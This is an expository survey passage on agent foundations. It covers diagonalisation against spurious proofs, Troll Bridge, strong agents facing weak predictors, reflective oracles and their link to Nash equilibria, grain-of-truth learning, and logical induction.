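Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. But his theorem suggests that agents of this kind can't avoid something like the rule, since the only reliable search order has the same effect.

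### A diagonal step without an oracle

An ordinary program can't check whether a statement has any proof, so Nesov also gives a version with a limit. This works because the agent only has to avoid predicting its action until it has acted.

If the agent checks proofs in order of length, it finds proofs of both correct statements in Newcomb's problem after some number of steps N, and can then decide. A diagonal step runs S for the first N steps, and if S produces a prediction of the agent's action in that time, the agent takes a different action. If S is sound, the agent can't predict its action before it decides.

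This still doesn't rule out a short proof of "if A = 1 then U = 0", because that statement doesn't directly predict the action. Nesov therefore extends the diagonal step to a larger number of steps, M. Suppose S proves within N steps both that A = 1 leads to 1,000,000 and that A = 1 leads to 0, with each proof at most L long. Together they give a proof that A is not 1, at most 2L plus a few lines long. If M is large enough to cover all proofs of that length, the diagonal step finds this proof and the agent chooses A = 1, which makes the proof's conclusion false. A sound system therefore can't prove the spurious statement within N steps.

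The extra protection takes a lot of computation. If S checks every possible text in order of length, M is at least about the square of N, because doubling the length roughly squares the number of texts. The designer also has to know L in advance, which the version with an oracle doesn't require.

A commenter called endoself pointed out that L might depend on N. The limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it could lengthen the proofs about the agent, which would require a higher limit, and so on. Nesov agreed that this was possible. In his Newcomb example, L stays the same because the two proofs don't use the agent's code. In other problems, the designer needs a value of L that is still large enough after M has been set from it. The code would at least have to describe M by a short formula, because M written out in full could have more digits than fit in a proof of length L, and then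 no such proof could quote the code.

### Predicting what follows from an action

The diagonal step prevents the agent from proving "I will take only the large box", but the agent can still prove "if I take only the large box, I will get $1,000,000". Nesov calls the first prediction unconditional and the second conditional. To choose, an agent needs only a conditional prediction for each option. An unconditional prediction doesn't help it compare the options, and in ordinary logic it makes the comparison unreliable, because once the agent proves which option it will take, it can prove every conditional about the options it rejects.

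The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the agent has to keep its conditional predictions. If the agent can prove that the other player will make the same choice it does, it has a reason to cooperate, even if it doesn't know beforehand that it will. Making the agent's decisions unpredictable in every respect would also remove these conditional predictions and make cooperation harder.

Spohn and Levi were nearly right about this kind of agent, which chooses well only if it can't prove what it will choose. But this is because it evaluates each option by adding "I take this option" to everything it can already prove. Hieronymi argues that people can decide whether to do something without seriously imagining the future in which they do the opposite. If so, they can be certain of their choice without having the agent's problem.

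### Troll Bridge

The diagonal step can itself lead to a bad decision. In an example that the online post *Troll Bridge* credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge or take a slower route through a stream. Taking the stream is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 10, and crossing when a troll blows up the bridge is worth −10. The troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the agent's formal system, is inconsistent.

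The simplest agent for this problem crosses exactly when it can prove that crossing is worth 10. It checks the highest value first, as Benson-Tilsen's theorem requires, so a proof that it won't cross would make it cross. Let Y be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10".

1. Suppose Y is provable and the agent crosses.
2. Since the agent crosses, the system must prove that crossing is worth 10. Together with Y, this gives a proof that the agent doesn't cross.
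3. The system can also check the proof that made the agent cross, and so prove that it does cross. The system is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, so U = −10.
5. So if Y is provable, then Y is true. The system can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves Y.

The agent concludes that crossing would destroy the bridge, so it takes the stream instead. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the bridge would have been safe.

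Refusing to cross is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its own system is consistent. The post objects to the agent's reasoning rather than its action. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of disaster, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* makes the same objection without the story. One action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the other always yields 5.

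When the agent reasons with probabilities, it takes the wrong action. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent that is certain of everything its system proves. It usually takes the option with the higher expected value, but its diagonal step makes it take any action to which it has given probability 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this step.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It would then never cross for the expected value, so it could cross only because of the diagonal step, in which case the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore proves that crossing leads to −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point and it thought its system almost certainly consistent, because it never weighs the risk.

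A commenter defended the agent by arguing that it can cross only after proving that crossing is a good idea, which requires a proof of its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system has such a proof. The post's author replied that a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. A player who starts from "I would have to be mad to play that" may reject a good move just because they never play it. The reply is convincing for the version with probabilities, where the agent had an ordinary reason to cross and ignored it.

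The post calls the result a catch-22, since the agent needs the diagonal step to avoid spurious proofs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes the same choice between obeying proofs about one's own action, which leaves an agent open to spurious proofs, and defying them, which leaves it open to Troll Bridge. Judged only by how often each problem would occur, the diagonal step is worth having. Spurious proofs can arise in a simple choice between two sums of money, while Troll Bridge needs an environment that punishes the agent for one particular feature of its reasoning.

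Casper also reports a possible solution by Abram Demski, which separates what the agent expects to happen if it crosses from what it can derive by assuming that it crosses. The agent can then follow the argument for disaster without having to lower its expectation, so it may still cross. Since it would cross for an ordinary reason, the Löb argument no longer works. But the agent relies on its initial expectations, and the proposal doesn't by itself make them accurate.

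### When a strong agent faces a weak predictor

An agent can also do badly by learning too much about someone else's prediction. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can run for only 1,000 steps, while the agent can run for a billion. Before choosing, the agent can simulate the predictor and find out what it predicted. This variant is called "agent simulates predictor".

Once the agent knows the prediction, it knows what is in the large box. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever it learns. A predictor that can work this out leaves the large box empty, so the agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have got $1,000,000.

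Nesov suggests applying the diagonal step to the predictor's output instead of the agent's. He assumes that the predictor searches for a proof that the agent will take only the large box and, if it finds none, predicts that the agent will take both. The agent runs its own proof search for M steps and takes both boxes if it proves that the prediction is one box. If both use sound proof systems, the agent can't find such a proof, because the predictor would then have proved that the agent takes only the large box, while the agent's rule would make it take both.

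The agent therefore doesn't learn the prediction during those M steps. It may still be able to prove that if it takes only the large box, the predictor has predicted this, which gives it a reason to take only that box. Nesov hopes that this also makes the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to understand.

Wei Dai, whose work on updateless decision theory preceded Nesov's post, doubted in a comment that this could work. If the predictor predicts one box, a step-by-step record of its calculation proves that it does. The proof's length is proportional to the predictor's running time, so an agent that checks all proofs up to that length must find it. The diagonal step could prevent this only by stopping the predictor from predicting one box.

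Nesov replied that M has to be very small compared with what the agent could do. The agent then finds the conditional proof early and acts before its search is long enough to reproduce the predictor's calculation. This answers Dai's objection, but only because the agent leaves most of its computing power unused. Lewis and Richardson's argument about computing time likewise implies that a weaker party can predict a stronger one by following its calculation only if the stronger one stops early.

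Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat in this way. Nesov had no complete answer. He suggested that an agent might try to make itself unable to predict many facts unconditionally, as long as it could still predict them conditionally on its own action. He thought this might be what it means to control a fact. His post leaves open the problem of proving that the agent and the predictor both settle on one box.

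A program that always takes only the large box, without reasoning, gets the million because even a weak predictor can read its code. But it would leave the small box behind even if nobody had made a prediction and both boxes were full. It is harder to design a general procedure that stops calculating early when knowing the prediction would cost it money, and keeps calculating when knowing more would help.

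## Oracles that answer borderline questions at random

A procedure that predicts a probability, instead of proving what it will do, still has to find the right probability. Grounded simulation only approximates it, and Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding it. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that use the same oracle.

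According to jessicata (2015, *Forum Digest*), Benja Fallenstein first developed the idea for statements of formal logic, and Paul Christiano then suggested using Turing machines instead.

### The definition

Fallenstein and colleagues consider programs that can toss coins and send queries to an oracle O. A query (M, p) asks whether the program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a fraction from 0 to 1. M may itself use O. Suppose for now that M halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

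- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1;
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 0, answer 1 or choose at random with any odds. Each call uses fresh randomness, so a program that repeats a borderline query may get a different answer the second time. The probability that O answers 1 to each query therefore describes the oracle completely.

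### Finding a probability by repeated queries

Each answer is only 0 or 1, but a series of queries can locate M's output probability as precisely as a program needs. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle answers 0 for p = 1/2, 1 for p = 1/4, 0 for p = 3/8 and 0 for p = 5/16, so the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.3125. Each query halves the interval, and ten queries narrow it to less than 0.001. If a tested fraction equals the probability, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to the right value because that value is an endpoint of both halves.

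Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this search never runs M. It needs only M's text, so a program can look up its own output probability without starting the regress of direct simulation.

A program can also use the oracle to output 1 with the same probability as M does. It picks a random number between 0 and 1, makes queries until that number lies outside the remaining interval, and outputs 1 if the number is below the interval and 0 if it is above. Each query has an even chance of ending the search, so the program needs two queries on average.

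However, no number of queries can show that a probability is exactly one half rather than extremely close to it. This matters for the procedure from the first section that has no correct prediction because it outputs 1 if p is below one half and 0 otherwise. A program with a reflective oracle has to make that comparison by querying the oracle, which may answer at random when p is exactly one half.

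### The two test procedures

The contrary program queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. The copying program makes the same query about itself and outputs the answer. We write x for the probability that the oracle answers 1.

| x | Contrary program outputs 1 with probability | Consistent? | Copying program outputs 1 with probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
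| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |
| between 0 and 1/2 | above 1/2 | no | below 1/2 | no |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | yes | 1/2 | yes |
| between 1/2 and 1 | below 1/2 | no | above 1/2 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | yes |

In the second row, for example, the contrary program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer 1, but the oracle answers 1 less than half the time. The only consistent probability of the contrary program outputting 1 is one half. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that every reflective oracle must answer 1 with probability one half when asked about this program.

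The same method solves the earlier example of an agent that picks option 1 if the stated probability of option 1 is at most 1/4, and option 0 otherwise. Written as a program, the agent queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/4 and reverses the answer. The oracle must answer 1 with probability 3/4, which makes the agent pick option 1 with probability 1/4.

For the copying program, 0, one half and 1 are all consistent, and the definition doesn't determine which one holds. If a copying program looks up its exact probability of outputting 1, instead of comparing it with one half, and then outputs 1 with that probability, every number from 0 to 1 is consistent.

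### Why a reflective oracle exists

These examples concern one program at a time, but a reflective oracle has to meet its conditions for all programs at once, and each program's behaviour may depend on the oracle's answers about many others. Fallenstein and colleagues use Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists.

Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous function, but the oracle's correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 as M's output probability passes p. Kakutani's theorem allows a map F that sends each point to a set of points. It guarantees a point x that belongs to its own set F(x) under the following conditions:

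- F acts on a space that is non-empty, convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and compact (in finitely many dimensions, closed and bounded).
- Every set F(x) is non-empty and convex.
- F has a closed graph. If points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in F(xₙ) converge to y, then y is in F(x).

For the procedure that outputs 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise, let F(p) be 1 when p is below one half, 0 when p is above it, and the whole interval from 0 to 1 when p is one half. The graph now has a vertical line where the jump was, and that line meets the diagonal at one half.

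For the oracle, a point in the space is a list that gives, for every query (M, p), the probability Q(M, p) that the oracle answers 1 and, for every M, a proposed value V(M) for the probability that M outputs 1. The list is infinitely long, but every number in it lies between 0 and 1, so the space is convex, and it is also compact if convergence means that each number converges separately.

The map F sends a list (Q, V) to all the lists (Q′, V′) that meet these requirements:

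1. Q′(M, p) is 1 if V(M) is greater than p, 0 if V(M) is less than p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
2. V′(M) follows from M's first step. If M halts at once with output 0 or 1, V′(M) is that output. If M takes an ordinary step, V′(M) is V(N), where N is the program that remains to run.
3. If the first step is a coin toss, V′(M) is the average of V for the two possible remainders, weighted by the coin's odds. If it is an oracle query, Q supplies the odds.

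Each requirement allows either a single value or a whole interval, so every set F(Q, V) is non-empty and convex. To check that the graph of F is closed, suppose that a sequence of lists converges to one in which V(M) is greater than p. From some point onwards, V(M) is greater than p, so Q′(M, p) is 1, and its limit is 1 too. The same argument works when the limit of V(M) is less than p, with 0 in place of 1. If the limit equals p, any value of Q′(M, p) is allowed. The equations for V′ also hold in the limit.

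This is why the oracle must be allowed to answer at random when V(M) equals p. If it had to answer 0 there, the required answer would stay at 1 as V(M) fell toward p, then switch to 0 at p itself. The graph would not be closed, so the theorem would not apply.

An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem gives a list that belongs to its own set. In this list, the oracle's answers agree with V. It remains to show that V(M) is M's real output probability. Applying the equations for V one step of M at a time shows that, for every T, V(M) is at least the probability that M has output 1 by step T and at most the probability that it has not output 0 by then. If M is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the bounds converge to the same value as T grows, so V(M) is correct and the oracle is reflective.

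If M might run forever, the bounds allow a range of values. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle can treat its probability of outputting 1 as any value from 0.3 to 0.5, as if the missing 0.2 were divided between the two outputs. Even if someone fixes the answers to some queries beforehand, the proof still gives an oracle that meets the conditions for all the other queries.

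### An agent that makes a single query

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, to maximise expected utility. A program W(a) describes what would happen if the agent took action a, and a utility function u gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1. Let U₀ and U₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1.

A helper program E runs W(0) and W(1) once each, takes the difference in utility, u(W(1)) − u(W(0)), adds 1 and divides by 2. It then outputs 1 with that probability. Averaged over everything random in the world,

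P(E = 1) = (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2.

The agent A sends the single query (E, 1/2) to the oracle and does whatever the answer says, so A = O(E, 1/2).

1. If U₁ is greater than U₀, P(E = 1) is greater than one half. The oracle answers 1, and the agent takes action 1.
2. If U₁ is less than U₀, P(E = 1) is less than one half. The oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0.
3. If they are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and both actions maximise expected utility.

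Conversely, if A always takes a best action, the oracle has met its two conditions for this query. With more than two actions, the agent can compare the first two, compare the better one with the third, and so on.

Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. Then P(E = 1) is 0.375, so the agent takes the $20. An agent could solve this problem without an oracle by running W(0) and W(1), but if the world contains other agents that do the same, each of them runs the others forever. With the oracle, every agent makes one query and stops, so a program that describes a world of such agents can still halt.

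The agent also avoids the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, because it compares two runs of W and never has to assume that it takes an action it has proved it won't take. But its designer has to supply W, a program that correctly describes what would happen under each action. The agents in the previous section ran into difficulties because they had to work this out from their own source code.

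In one version of the story of the traveller whom Death awaits in Aleppo or Damascus, Death chooses a city by running the traveller's program. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability a, the chance of survival is 1 − a in Aleppo and a in Damascus. So P(E = 1) is 1 − a, where 1 stands for Aleppo, and the traveller, like the contrary program, goes to each city half the time. Death then finds the traveller only half the time, because Death's run of the program gets its own random answer from the oracle. The oracle therefore solves a different problem from the original, in which Death's predictions were very reliable.

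### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the choices match, and player 2 wins it if they differ. No pair of definite predictions is stable, because the losing player would switch if it knew the other's choice. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley expects him to think.

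Let both players be agents of the kind just described, where 1 means heads, 0 means tails and winning has a utility of 1. Player 1 plays heads with probability p, and player 2 plays heads with probability q.

Player 1 wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. Its helper program E₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability

(q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q.

Player 2 wins with probability 1 − p by playing heads and p by playing tails, so its helper program E₂ outputs 1 with probability

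((1 − p) − p + 1)/2 = 1 − p.

The oracle has to answer both queries correctly:

1. If q is greater than one half, the oracle makes player 1 play heads, so p = 1. Then 1 − p = 0, so the oracle makes player 2 play tails and q = 0, a contradiction.
2. If q is less than one half, player 1 plays tails, so p = 0. Then 1 − p = 1, so player 2 plays heads and q = 1, again a contradiction.
3. So q is one half. Since player 2 therefore plays both heads and tails, its query must be a borderline case, which means that 1 − p is one half and p is too.

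Each player correctly predicts the probabilities of the other's moves, but not which move the other will make on any one occasion. The randomness comes from the oracle, not from the players themselves. The players' moves are independent because separate calls to the oracle are independent.

### Nash equilibria

The solution of Matching Pennies is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. A strategy can be mixed, meaning that it assigns probabilities to the player's moves.

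Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of such agents with two moves each. The agents' probabilities of choosing 1 form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets its conditions for all the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2), where Eᵢ is agent i's helper program. In an equilibrium, an agent must choose the move with the higher expected payoff, and may mix the two only if their payoffs are equal. The oracle's two conditions impose the first requirement, and its freedom to answer borderline queries at random allows the mixing.

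So every reflective oracle makes the agents play some equilibrium. Every equilibrium also comes from some reflective oracle, because one can fix the oracle's answers to the agents' queries to match the equilibrium, and the existence proof shows that the remaining answers can be chosen consistently. In the summary, jessicata calls this a one-to-one correspondence, which is slightly too strong because oracles that differ only in their answers about unrelated programs produce the same equilibrium.

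If both players win when their moves match, the first helper program outputs 1 with probability q and the second with probability p. Each player then copies the other's predicted move, as the copying program copies its own. The consistent answers are that both play 0, both play 1, or each plays 0 or 1 with equal probability. These are the game's three equilibria.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect. Each agent compares its moves while holding the other's fixed, so it defects even against an exact copy of itself, whereas two FairBots cooperate. The defection comes from the agent's decision rule, not the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, which can make cooperation the better choice.

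### Building an oracle from a game

The oracle's answers can also come from the equilibria of a game. Fallenstein and colleagues construct such a game for any finite set of queries whose programs make a limited number of oracle calls and ask only about queries in the set. The game for the contrary program has three players.

The main player's probability of choosing 1 represents the oracle's answer. Choosing 0 always gives the main player a utility of one half, the threshold in the query. Choosing 1 gives it a utility equal to what the contrary program would output if a second player, the copy player, supplied the oracle's answer. That output is 1 if the copy player chooses 0, and 0 otherwise.

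The third player makes the copy player choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. It bets either that the copy player chooses 1 and the main player 0, or the reverse. The copy player wins by choosing the move that makes the bet fail. Let s be the main player's probability of choosing 1 and c the copy player's. When s is strictly between 0 and 1, the third player must be indifferent between its two bets in equilibrium, so c(1 − s) = (1 − c)s, which simplifies to c = s. The same result holds when s is 0 or 1.

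Choosing 1 therefore gives the main player an expected payoff of 1 − s, while choosing 0 gives 1/2, and the only equilibrium has s = 1/2. The separate copy player is necessary because, if the payoff depended on the main player's own move, choosing 1 would always yield nothing and the main player would always choose 0, which is the wrong answer for the oracle.

In general, n queries about programs that each make at most B oracle calls need a game with n(2B + 1) players. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so suitable answers exist for any such set of queries, and the proof doesn't need the infinite-dimensional theorem. Any algorithm for finding equilibria can also find these answers.

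### A complete table of probabilities

Lawvere's theorem rules out a complete table, one that contains every possible row, if each answer must be 0 or 1. The converse Lawvere problem is whether a complete table can exist if each answer can be any number from 0 to 1.

The original problem, from topology, is to find a space X and a continuous map from X onto the set of all continuous functions from X to [0,1]. One can think of X as a space of agents in which, for every continuous way of reacting to other agents, some agent reacts that way. No such space exists in one natural version of the problem, which requires the set of functions to have the exponential topology.

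Reflective oracles solve a version of the problem in which "computable with the oracle" replaces "continuous". Suppose we number all the programs that can use an oracle O and make a table whose entry in row i and column n is the probability that O's answers assign to program i outputting 1 on input n. A series of queries can locate this number even if program i sometimes fails to halt, so every entry is defined and the table is itself computable with O. If one of these programs always halts and outputs 1 with probability g(n) on each input n, O's answers must match those probabilities, so g is one of the rows.

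The diagonal argument rules out such a table for ordinary programs, because reversing the diagonal produces a row that is missing.

Replacing each diagonal entry v with 1 − v gives a sequence that is computable with O, so it is the row of some program d. The entry in row d and column d then equals 1 minus itself, so it is one half, and there is no contradiction. A rule that wrote 1 for every diagonal entry below one half and 0 for the rest would cause a contradiction, but no program with O can compute it, because that would require distinguishing exactly one half from slightly less.

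Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a related gap for programs that predict sequences of digits. For any deterministic oracle, an optimal predictor for the relevant class of hypotheses is not computable with that oracle. A stronger oracle makes the predictor computable, but it also enlarges the class, so the gap returns. With a fixed reflective oracle, the class contains an optimal predictor for itself.

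### How closely a program can approximate the oracle

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3, a second program could use it to estimate the oracle's answer about the second program itself at p = 1/2, then output 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise. The second program uses no randomness, so its output is certain and the oracle must give a definite answer about it. An estimate within 1/3 is accurate enough to identify that answer, so the program does the opposite, which is a contradiction. A program that queries the oracle directly avoids this contradiction because the oracle can answer at random.

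Leike and colleagues nevertheless prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that converge to its answers. Their method arranges all queries in a list and searches for the oracle in stages:

1. At stage k, a candidate assigns answer probabilities to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
2. The search runs the programs in those queries for k steps with the candidate's answers, allowing for the rounding. This gives lower bounds on their probabilities of outputting 0 and 1.
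3. It rejects the candidate if a bound contradicts an answer. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability at least 0.6, the candidate must answer 1 when asked about 0.5.
4. If the candidate passes, the search tries to extend it to stage k + 1. If no extension passes, the search goes back and tries another candidate.

The search can always continue, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded answers pass every test. Each stage has finitely many candidates, so the search changes its choice at that stage only finitely many times. The resulting oracle is reflective because any violation would have appeared at some stage. But the program can't determine when its current guess is final, since that guess may still fail a later test.

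This result limits how much a reflective oracle can help in deciding halting. Suppose a program could use the limit-computable oracle to decide whether any ordinary program halts. It could then check whether the guesses for a given answer would ever again change by more than some amount, and wait until they would not. This would let it calculate the oracle's answers to within 1/3, which leads to the contradiction above. Leike and colleagues conclude that no single program can decide halting with every reflective oracle.

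Some oracles can still contain the solution to the halting problem. We can give each ordinary program its own copying program, and fix the oracle's answer about the copying program as 1 if the ordinary program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Both answers are consistent for a copying program, and the existence proof supplies the rest. The result is a reflective oracle that decides halting, though it can't be limit-computable. The freedom in the definition can therefore determine how much information the oracle contains about ordinary programs.

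### Objections

The most obvious objection is that nobody can build a reflective oracle, because no algorithm can answer every query about every program. Limit-computability only partly answers this objection, since a program that must act by a deadline has no measure of how good its current guess is. Uncomputability is less of a problem for small cases. For example, predicting how two particular agents will play Matching Pennies requires answers to two queries, which an ordinary calculation can find.

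A more serious problem is that the theory doesn't specify which reflective oracle to use. The programmer determines what the copying procedure does under grounded simulation or proof search, but neither the programmer nor the copying program determines it under a reflective oracle. The search by Leike and colleagues finds one oracle, but which one depends on the order in which the search lists queries and tries candidates, which is unrelated to what would be good for the agents.

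All the programs also have to use the same oracle. Suppose two players each win if their moves match, but player 1 uses an oracle in which both play 1 and player 2 uses one in which both play 0. Each oracle is reflective and each player responds correctly to its own prediction, yet the moves don't match and both predictions are wrong. Using different oracles wouldn't cause this problem in Matching Pennies, because under every reflective oracle both players choose each move with probability one half. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting "a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs. Agents with a shared oracle can therefore predict one another consistently, but in games with several equilibria, giving them the same oracle assumes the agreement that a theory of coordination would have to explain.

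## Agents that learn to predict themselves

The oracle-based agents in the previous section start with a correct program for their world, but a learning agent has to find one from experience. If its world contains the agent itself or others like it, the correct program may not be among those it considers.

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a prior probability. After every observation, it raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers that of the others. Its own prediction, called the mixture, is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

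Suppose the true hypothesis has prior probability w. The mixture then gives every sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. If a prediction's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log₂(1/w) bits. With a prior of one in a thousand, the excess is at most ten bits over the agent's whole future, so large errors must become rare. This guarantee requires w to be greater than zero.

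### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

This condition is hard to meet because a Bayesian agent is usually more complex than its hypotheses. If the hypotheses are all the programs that answer within 1,000 steps, an agent that runs them all needs more than 1,000 steps, so it isn't one of its own hypotheses. When two such agents meet, neither has a hypothesis that describes the other. Adding the missing strategy to the list of hypotheses doesn't help. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, a longer list changes the predictions of the agent that uses it, so its best strategy may become one that the other agent's list lacks. The list has to be a fixed point,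 meaning that it already contains the best strategies of agents that use it.

Leike and colleagues give an example, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, of a small list of strategies that contains its own best responses. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. An agent that expects such an opponent does best to cooperate until it thinks a defection is close and then defect. This strategy is also on the list. If "tit for tat" is added, the best response is no longer on the list.

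Their 2016 solution for large classes takes as hypotheses all probabilistic programs that can query one fixed reflective oracle.

1. The oracle assigns output probabilities even to programs that never halt, so every program gives a complete hypothesis.
2. A program with the same oracle can calculate the mixture of all these hypotheses, so the mixture is in the class.
3. Given the mixture, such a program can choose the better of two actions, as in the previous section, so the agent that acts best on these beliefs is in the class too.
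4. A computable game played by such agents is, from the point of view of any one of them, just another program in the class.

The class contains every computable strategy, and its agents can learn to predict opponents as powerful as themselves.

An agent can predict accurately and still make bad decisions. Leike and colleagues show this with two agents that play repeated Matching Pennies without knowing the game. Player 1, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while Player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. Player 2 could instead win them all by playing tails, tails, heads. Both keep to their routines because they started out almost certain that any departure would mean earning nothing ever again, and they never correct this belief because they never test it.

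Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. It therefore tries actions that it would reject if it weighed all its hypotheses together. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, then for every ε > 0, the probability that any given agent is within ε of its best possible payoff against the others converges to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents don't know the rules, but they don't learn how the others would respond in situations that never arise.

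### The 2025 extension

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, point out that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, where the players know the game and don't use Thompson sampling. They construct a mixture strategy that gives weight to every strategy in the class and itself belongs to the class. Each player uses this mixture to predict its opponents and plays a best response to that prediction. In a known, computable repeated game where every player sees all moves, the players' behavior then almost surely comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. The players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

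In Matching Pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent always has a deterministic best response. These players randomise only because the oracle breaks exact ties between their options.

Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such results. John Nachbar proved that in games like Matching Pennies, no class of strategies can meet four conditions together. One of them, purity, requires that for each randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy whose every move has more than some fixed probability under the randomising one. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class breaks this condition because it contains a relative of the contrary procedure. In round t, this strategy queries the oracle about what program number t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic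 strategy in the class is program number t for some t, so its move in round t has probability zero under the contrary strategy.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young had a different objection. If we add a small random amount to each payoff, exact ties almost never occur, so rational players almost never randomise. In Matching Pennies, the players then can't predict each other and both respond well. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't allow payoffs to be changed by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can make the values of two options equal through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never halt. This answers the objection within the theory, but the result depends heavily on the oracle, because Foster and Young's argument still applies without something to arrange exact ties.

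Wyeth and colleagues concede that it is hard to justify assuming that separate players share one oracle. They find it more reasonable to assume that a single agent uses the same oracle in its beliefs about itself and about its environment.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a program that needs no oracle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own future outputs, and revises them every day. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A separate process publishes more proved theorems each day.

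The traders are efficient programs. Each day, a trader submits a rule that gives the number of shares it would buy or sell at any given prices. The rule must be continuous, so a trader can't buy ten shares at every price below 50 cents and sell ten at every price above it.

The market sets each day's prices at a fixed point of these rules. Suppose there is only one sentence, and at price v the traders together want to buy 3 − 5v shares, where a negative number means they want to sell. The function sends v to v + (3 − 5v), except that any result above 1 becomes 1 and any result below 0 becomes 0. Its fixed point is v = 0.6, where the traders want no shares and so can't profit. If they want 3 − 2v shares instead, the fixed point is v = 1, where they can't profit because they pay $1 for a share that never returns more than $1.

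With many sentences, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for the whole list of prices. The program searches for an approximate fixed point, stopping when it finds prices at which the traders together can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from their trades on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Their combined gains over all days are therefore at most $1. The program also limits each trader's losses, so that one trader's losses can't hide another's gains. As a result, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues call this the logical induction criterion and derive their other results from it.

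One of these results concerns sentences about their own prices. For each day n, let sₙ be the sentence "the price of sₙ on day n is below p", where p is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The price of sₙ on day n converges to p as n grows. If it were below p − 0.01 on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them on those days. If it were above p + 0.01 on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them.

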